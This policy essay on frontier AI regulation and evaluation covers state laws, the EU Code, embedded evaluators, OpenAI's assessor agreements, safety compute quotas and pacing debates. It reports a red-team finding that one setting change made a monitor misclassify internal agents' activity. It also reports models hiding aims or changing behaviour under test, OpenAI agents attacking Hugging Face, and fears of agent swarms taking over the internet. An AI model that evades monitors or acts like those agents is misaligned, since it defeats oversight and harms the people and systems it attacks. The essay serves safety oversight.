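In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. The state passed SB 53 the following year. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), calls SB 53 the first law in the country to regulate frontier developers.

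In September 2026 the president and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The table compares some central provisions of these measures with the European Code and a proposal for federal testing. The details of SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

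| Measure | Status | What developers have to provide | Who receives or checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Forecasts, tests, scenarios, risk estimates and a report on the model | AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | State Office of Emergency Services |
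| Illinois's SB 315 | State law | A published framework that covers, among other things, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk | Independent auditor, every year |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with no legal force | Internal safety controls | Outside auditor and a board committee |
| Mandatory federal testing | Proposal | Access to a model before release | CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models |

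The summaries required in California cover internal use, the stage that METR thought developers were neglecting. But a company has to send a summary of "any" assessment it has made, so officials learn what the company found, although the provision doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be.

The annual audit in Illinois is stricter because someone outside the company has to check that it complied. But an auditor needs definite commitments to check. If a framework relies on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", two auditors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the company had followed it.

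The federal proposal has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. How much the requirement constrains developers would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. If five developers each released four models a year and every evaluation took one team 20 business days, CAISI would need 400 team-days a year, which is more than one team can work. Simultaneous releases would require extra teams working in parallel. The institute also questions the plan to use private assessors, because it thinks government assessment could be faster with only about five frontier developers.

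AI developers can be sued over safety under laws that apply to businesses in general. California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News reports. State Attorney General Rob Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press. If a court agrees, companies could be penalized for breaking safety promises that no law required them to make. Developers would have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

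### The case for evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models over an internet connection, so they learn little about how a developer uses its models internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with almost as much access as an employee. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, want frontier developers to host embedded evaluators now.

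METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this weakness would have been hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

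Apollo Research (2026) also argues that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers, because the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. It wants outsiders to review training runs too, because detecting a model that hides its aims takes skills that a developer doesn't need for building its products. An outside group could develop those skills once and use them at several companies, though this would save effort only if more than one company let the group in. The group could also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion.

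Developers have reasons for caution, since visiting evaluators might overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, company-owned computers and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a rival. They point to US banking, where some senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. An AI developer that gives evaluators access may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues admit that this could discourage companies from taking part while the assessments are voluntary. This is a good argument for making them compulsory, because all developers would then face the same risk.

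The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that outsiders can bring independence and special expertise, but says their work can't replace a company's own safety processes. The small amount of labour in one outside investigation supports this. In July and August, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, a combined total of at most 18 working days. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

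### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, the same day California sued the company. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describe what each organisation will do.

Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help fix faults.

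Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months, much more than in the earlier trials. But Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because a developer can change its models and monitoring soon after outside evaluators leave.

The agreements also give OpenAI considerable control over what the assessors see. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones concludes from these limits that the assessments are not truly independent. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI,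 but the terms the article cites come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

Apollo has negotiated some protection for its two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

The rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. The rule protects the company against rumours, but it also makes the most damaging testimony especially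 hard to publish.

Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which covers independent assessment of its safety controls. Thezvi worries that the company is replacing Altman's promise with these weaker commitments, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

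### Who the evaluators depend on

Under the European Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. An organisation that earned most of its income from a single developer would clearly fail this test, but even an unpaid evaluator could depend on the developer for permission to do further evaluations. The Code also gives some protection to outsiders who study a model after release, if they follow its conditions on security and disclosure. The developer may not retaliate against them and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

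Goodfire's role shows why independence is difficult to judge. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish them. Helping a developer repair a model can reduce risk, but an organisation that helped to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge whether the run is safe. Financial auditors face a similar conflict if they check accounts they helped to prepare.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on checking developers' safety and security claims, finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in other industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The four-month visit by Apollo is closer to the lower end in duration, but Apollo's access to training data and unreleased models goes well beyond a tester's ordinary access.

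Charnock and colleagues expect that more embedded work may also require evaluators to move people away from tests before release, at least until they can hire more. If an organisation with twelve qualified people sends six into a developer for four months, it has six left to test every other company's models during that time.

### Whether effort moves towards effects on society

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how a developer monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. OpenAI's four assessors will work on much the same subjects. These are sensible choices after the incidents of 2026, but embedded evaluation has so far shifted effort towards what happens inside the company, and none of the four will study what a release does to wages, schools or the people who maintain free software.

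Signatories to the European Code may evaluate a model's effects as well as its capabilities. They must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and collect information after its release. When they examine a risk, they consider whether it could set off chain reactions, how many people use the model, and how the balance between attackers and defenders might change.

These requirements could cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering. A developer that listed public mental health as a systemic risk would have to write scenarios about it. If a planned update undermined the argument that this risk was acceptable, the developer would have to finish a new assessment before putting the update into use.

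But the developer could also leave the risk off its list, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker chatbots can flatter people too. Unemployment fits the definition better, because the number of jobs a model can do depends on how capable it is. The developer still first judges whether unemployment counts, whereas it has to assess weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control in every case. A company with limited staff will probably do the compulsory work first.

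Developers could easily miss the backlog of software flaws under the same rules. The rules require them to assess the risk that a model helps attackers, but the backlog came from defenders. Developers would notice it only if somebody considered how the reports affected the volunteers who had to deal with them.

A developer must attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, record changes to its framework and keep documents on each model for ten years. This paperwork takes time that staff could spend on testing, but it also helps a regulator notice a bad test. For instance, a sample might show that a model scored badly only because the software kept crashing.

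The Code therefore probably does more to raise the standard of testing and record-keeping than to make developers study social effects. The AI Office could change that by objecting when a company leaves out a plausible risk to employment or mental health, or sums up a long chain of effects as "moderate". At the July meeting, the Office explained how data on actual use can help developers assess systemic risks. It receives the full reports, so it can see which companies have written scenarios about anything beyond the four compulsory risks.

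## The dispute over how much to test and how fast to build

The European Code of Practice requires "appropriate" staff, money and compute for managing large risks but sets no amount. People who have tried to work out the right amount disagree widely. Some want a fixed share of spending for safety, some want developers to slow down, and others think society learns most about new models by using them. Most of their proposals concern safety work in general, not just testing.

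### A fixed share for safety

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and many colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic has published figures for only one week, in which safety received 6 percent of its research compute. If the proposed one-third minimum applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise that share more than fivefold.

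A commitment set as a percentage of resources has the advantage of growing with the company. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, by contrast, became a smaller share of the company's computing power as it bought more chips.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety research, because much safety work also makes a model easier to sell. A company with a safety research quota could count that work towards it without changing what it does.

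The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a solution to this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to publish the results and code from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

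Researchers might avoid studying a company's best models if publishing their papers would reveal how those models work. Tests of dangerous abilities are even harder to publish, since nobody should release a working method for getting a model to carry out cyberattacks. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions and would start with a quota of about 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies wasted it. If the arrangement worked, the quota could rise to around 25 percent. Developers would also have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, so the higher quota would leave about 5 percent for building capabilities.

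One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no American statute mentions compute allocation. Congress would have to pass a new law, and the reader doubts it could do so in time.

Even an honest quota measures only what goes in. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that half of what a developer now learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of all compute, and learning at a share of 5 percent has a speed of 1, then:

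speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent increases the speed by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 to 25 percent increases the speed by only 62 percent.

Giving up some AI services to support safety research can still bring a large benefit. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, if customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services over that period, mostly early on, to support safety research, the chance of losing control of AI would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk were lower. Both starting figures are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent is Gan's more optimistic alternative.

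A regulator could instead take the compute from capability research, which would delay better models. Gan finds that this often sacrifices less than the alternative when research already uses most of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures the compute should come from capability research.

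Gan's results are also evidence against a constant quota. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, so Gan would use more of the compute at the start. The AI Futures Project has a different worry about timing, which is that a constant limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful to safety researchers.

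### Spending until it stops paying

Economists usually ask when spending another dollar stops being worthwhile, rather than setting a fixed share. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this approach to the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000).

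Jones uses Covid-19 as a comparison. It had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their activity. He admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk doesn't mean that $100,000 would remove it. Jones therefore derives a condition for the best share of income to spend, s:

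s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a cautious estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and V at 180, which is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is 1.8 percent of GDP.

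His full model replaces η with two assumptions about how spending reduces the risk. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of the risk, and spending a year's entire GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part. In the main case both are 0.5, the initial risk is 1 percent, and society has ten years before the danger arrives. The table gives the best yearly spending and the risk that would remain.

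| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending works less well (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Spending works better (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

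The best amount to spend on testing first rises and then falls as that spending becomes more effective. People have better uses for their money when testing achieves little, and they need to spend less on it once it becomes very effective.

If it does very little, the best amount is zero. Jones finds that this happens roughly when:

ξ × T × W < 1

T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case W is 0.6, so the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and heavy spending makes sense. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. So whether society should spend about a sixth of national income or nothing can depend on ξ, which nobody has measured.

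Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent. The average across all the simulations was 8.1 percent. These shares depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they aren't the odds that society should spend that much.

One percent of US GDP is around $290 billion a year. At the rate of that one week in July, Anthropic's safety compute would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Jones's figure covers everything that society might do, so no single company should be expected to match it, but the gap is very large. It may be hard to spend $290 billion well, because qualified people are scarce. A much bigger budget could pay to train more of them, but that would take years.

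Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even higher figure. They calculate that society should pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for doubting such dangers. But their comparison assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so the figure measures what safety is worth, not what a safety budget would achieve.

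*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would harm people. It might have reasons to help them, in which case the risk δ is smaller than Jones assumes. But even with an initial risk of 0.5 percent, the best amount to spend in his model is 8.3 percent of GDP, so the risk would have to be far lower than he assumes to justify current spending.

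Jones also doesn't divide the money between testing and other safety work, and testing would need an effectiveness figure of its own.

### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

Some work takes time no matter how much money is spent on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on their risks can keep up. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

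His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

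In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories then included roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are based on LinkedIn's staff counts and include employees in every kind of job. Many of the companies' senior researchers also signed.

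The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, checked the letter's claims and found good support for the one that AI models are taking over more of the work of AI research. It is less clear whether this has made models improve faster. Anthropic's measurements show a new, steeper trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August. That weakens Amodei's first reason, though a sharp acceleration could still come once AI does nearly all of the research.

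IFP also reports that AI models can speed up safety research, which supports Amodei's view that time is worth more now than in 2023. On one open problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for human researchers with a similar amount of time. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and only two human researchers took part.

Slowing down may add less time than expected. In Gan's model, halving the compute for capability research extends the 18-month period to only about 22 months, because the supply of compute keeps growing and research doesn't slow in proportion. Gan also separates the risk of training a stronger model, which doesn't depend on speed, from the risk of running a dangerous one, which grows with every month of use. A slower pace therefore helps only if what researchers learn in the extra time outweighs the added risk from longer use.

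People who might benefit from advanced AI would have to wait as well. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who believes the risk is several percent and that safety research works could easily expect a reduction that large. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would conclude that the delay does more harm than good, because the risk is too small to fall by that much.

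Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the employees' letter is far too mild. Thezvi quotes his complaint that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Soares also thinks security measures would be useless against AI that rapidly improves itself. If he is right, developing AI somewhat more slowly would only delay the disaster.

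IFP has the opposite worry, that "pacing" is vague enough to justify almost any restriction. It proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute to safety research, to strengthening society's defences, or to spreading existing AI more widely. People who expect no acceleration could accept such a rule because they would expect it never to take effect.

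The AI Futures Project suggests limiting which models companies may use for their own research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then normally get a model before the company could use it to help build its successors. That would address METR's complaint that developers use powerful new models internally while outsiders know little about them.

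The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the total would reach about 42 percent. The group acknowledges that this is high and contrasts it with aviation. It chose the ceiling for an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk and the United States wants to stay ahead of China. Such a ceiling would require much better risk models than existing ones.

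### Whether the industry can slow itself

Many objections to Amodei's plan concern who would be in charge. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can punish a bank. An evaluator invited by a company can only publish a report, if the terms of the invitation allow it.

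Amodei partly agrees. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development, since it would cover those that refuse to cooperate. Two months after the essay, Anthropic delayed its next model. The delay is evidence against the view that the essay was only marketing, though it doesn't prove that companies can regulate themselves.

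Coordination between companies could also break competition law, because an agreement to develop products more slowly looks like a cartel. Amodei wants the government to permit some of it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't think developers have to wait for an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He is clearly right about the first step, at least, because a company can let evaluators in and publish its test results without an agreement with its rivals.

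### Releasing in steps and learning from use

OpenAI has long favoured what it calls iterative deployment. It releases models in steps, watches how people use them and makes corrections. The argument is that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a new model, but regular releases let a developer learn from small mistakes and give everyone else time to adapt. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's leaders call the other half of their approach "AI resilience", meaning the organisations, systems and people that help society anticipate, withstand and quickly recover from disruption.

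In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků starts from much the same fact, that some dangers appear only after release, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build at all. His examples are old but show the problem. Researchers removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on a few harmful examples, sometimes for as little as $200. Developers found that connecting a model to more tools could give it dangerous abilities it lacked on its own. Developers also can't always control how a model is released, as when Meta's early LLaMA model leaked.

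David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. OpenAI's answer to Collingridge's dilemma is to learn about the harm faster, while Janků's is to act before anyone knows for certain what the harm will be.

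Either answer can be right, depending on the effect. Learning from use worked fairly well for the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could withdraw within days. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it. Iterative deployment also depends on each step being small. When a new model can suddenly find thousands of software flaws, even a release to about 50 partners is a large step for the volunteers who have to fix those flaws.

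In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much more of the work of preventing harm should happen outside the developer. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information needed to distinguish advertising from an attempt to steal a password. That information lies with the people and systems around the model, so filters that catch fraudulent emails may protect people better than a model that refuses to write them. The two also expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would give society time to build defences.

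The backlog of software flaws supports the first half of their argument, because the people who maintained the code were the bottleneck. But the backlog formed within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which counts against the second half. Attackers and volunteers with free tools don't have to wait for a large organisation to change its procedures.

Building defences also takes money, and the people who need protection often have little. Anthropic's defensive programme, for example, offered far more for finding flaws than for repairing them. A developer that relies on resilience to justify a quick release should be able to say who will pay for the defences and whether they will be ready by the release.

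### Rivals at home and abroad

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement among developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that no single company can go first. Models of races also suggest that developers can't slow down alone, except when the danger is large or rivals can observe one another.

President Trump applies a similar argument to countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The argument assumes that a lead in AI brings decisive power, that China won't slow down, and that an American slowdown would therefore give up the lead.

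*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a lead in AI would bring military dominance. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model would be decisive when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. He also asks why anyone expects the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Amodei himself warns that such a system could escape human control.

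The AI Futures Project challenges the third premise. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models, and may also steal algorithms or whole models. If American companies slow down, there is less to copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is nine months behind, half of its progress comes from copying, and the United States halves its pace for a year. If the copied half of China's progress slows in proportion, China advances by nine months' worth of work while the United States advances by six. The gap shrinks from nine months to six, whereas without copying it would shrink to three.

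A slowdown at home would therefore still shrink the lead, but by less than it first appears. How much less depends on how much Chinese developers actually copy. Better security would reduce the copying, and a company that stopped it entirely would deprive its rivals of help but also lose this reason for slowing down.

A joint agreement would avoid the loss. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which *total research transparency would be nice* describes as essentially an arms control deal, would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither had to fear the other cutting corners. But China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes, and the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

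That suspicion is understandable. Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping America's lead, and IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment alongside talks with Beijing. Each policy makes sense on its own, but a Chinese official might well conclude that the talks are meant to preserve an American advantage. IFP's proposals for checking compliance with an agreement, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify, would help because neither side would have to trust the other's intentions.

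American policy is also less consistent than Trump's words suggest. The government has refused a general slowdown but has still held back particular models because of what they could do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict parts of it after officials judged its capabilities similar. Officials needed evidence about the models to make these decisions, so testing is useful even to a country determined to win.

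### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Opponents of early regulation often say that lawmakers should wait until they know what the dangers are. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar arguments to delay regulation for years. They add that AI developers hold much of the evidence, so the first rules should make companies produce and share it.

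Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, put more weight on basing policy on evidence, but they also want governments to help produce that evidence faster, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. Both papers therefore support rules that generate information. The harder dispute is over rules that stop a company from building or selling something.

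Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restriction would cost $1 billion a year and that there is a 10 percent chance the danger it guards against is real. If the danger is real, there is a 20 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster within the year, which the restriction would prevent. Waiting a year then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, so it is better to act now. If the government could repair three-quarters of the damage afterwards, the expected cost of waiting would be only $500 million, and waiting would be the better choice. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on whether people can undo the harm.

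Each side can point to the incidents of 2026. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers call them a "warning shot", and OpenAI used the same words about the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who prefers to wait could answer that the warning came before any great disaster, as it should. But nobody can count on getting a warning that is both clear and harmless, and OpenAI learned of this attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

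IFP looks for measures that are worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. It suggests, for example, a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government testers at CAISI. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in a day. If the fears prove exaggerated, the country will have lost little and will still have people who understand AI.

### Whether testing rules favour large companies

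The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. It adds that METR's funders have ties to Anthropic's leadership, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A payment of that size would seriously threaten any evaluator's independence.

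The worry about cost is partly right. Suppose every new model needed a $10 million assessment. That is about 0.1 percent of what Epoch estimates Anthropic spent in 2025, but more than 3 percent of what the Chinese developer MiniMax spent in the first nine months of that year. A quota is fairer in this respect because it takes the same share from every company. But a new company with no finished model and no customers could find it impossible to follow a rule that companies must use 70 percent of their compute to serve customers.

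Lawmakers can limit the problem by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models, as the European Code does. Most small companies would then face no new costs, but the few that tried to catch up with the leaders would face them just as they became serious competitors. Publicly funded testers would help, since a small company could have its model tested without hiring a team.

The remaining burden on small developers may be unavoidable, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that built it. Exempting small developers would protect competition but leave a gap in safety, so lawmakers have to decide how to balance competition against safety.

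### Disagreements of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Anthropic and Epoch AI disagree about whether AI progress has accelerated, and another year of measurements should show who is right. Researchers could also quantify the copying argument by measuring how much Chinese developers gain from American models.

It would be most useful to learn what additional testing achieves, because changing that assumption alone can lower Jones's answer from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero. Apollo Research's four-month visit to OpenAI offers a chance to find out. If its six evaluators discover most of the serious problems in the first two weeks, long delays for testing will be hard to justify. If they are still finding serious problems in the fourth month, a few days of testing before a release can't be enough. Evidence from one visit to one company wouldn't settle the question,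 but it would be better than the guesses Jones had to use.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. When Jones counts just one future generation, the best amount of spending almost doubles, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. No experiment can show whether people who don't yet exist should count. People also differ over how much risk is worth taking for a great benefit. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, but they conclude that society should build it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might cure could reasonably accept a higher risk.

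Facts and values are easy to confuse in the argument about waiting for evidence. People who say "we don't know enough to regulate" are making a claim about the science, but also judging that an unnecessary rule is worse than a preventable disaster, while those who say "we don't know enough to release" are making the opposite judgement. Two people could agree on every probability in the example of the $1 billion restriction and still disagree, if one of them gives the disaster more weight than its average cost.

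Who should decide is also mostly a question of values. Karpf could accept all of Amodei's forecasts and still not want the head of a leading AI company to set the pace. OpenAI's leaders say they want power spread widely, yet their company chooses which organisations may use Astra's full cyber abilities. Better tests would show more about what such a model can do, but not who has the right to release it.
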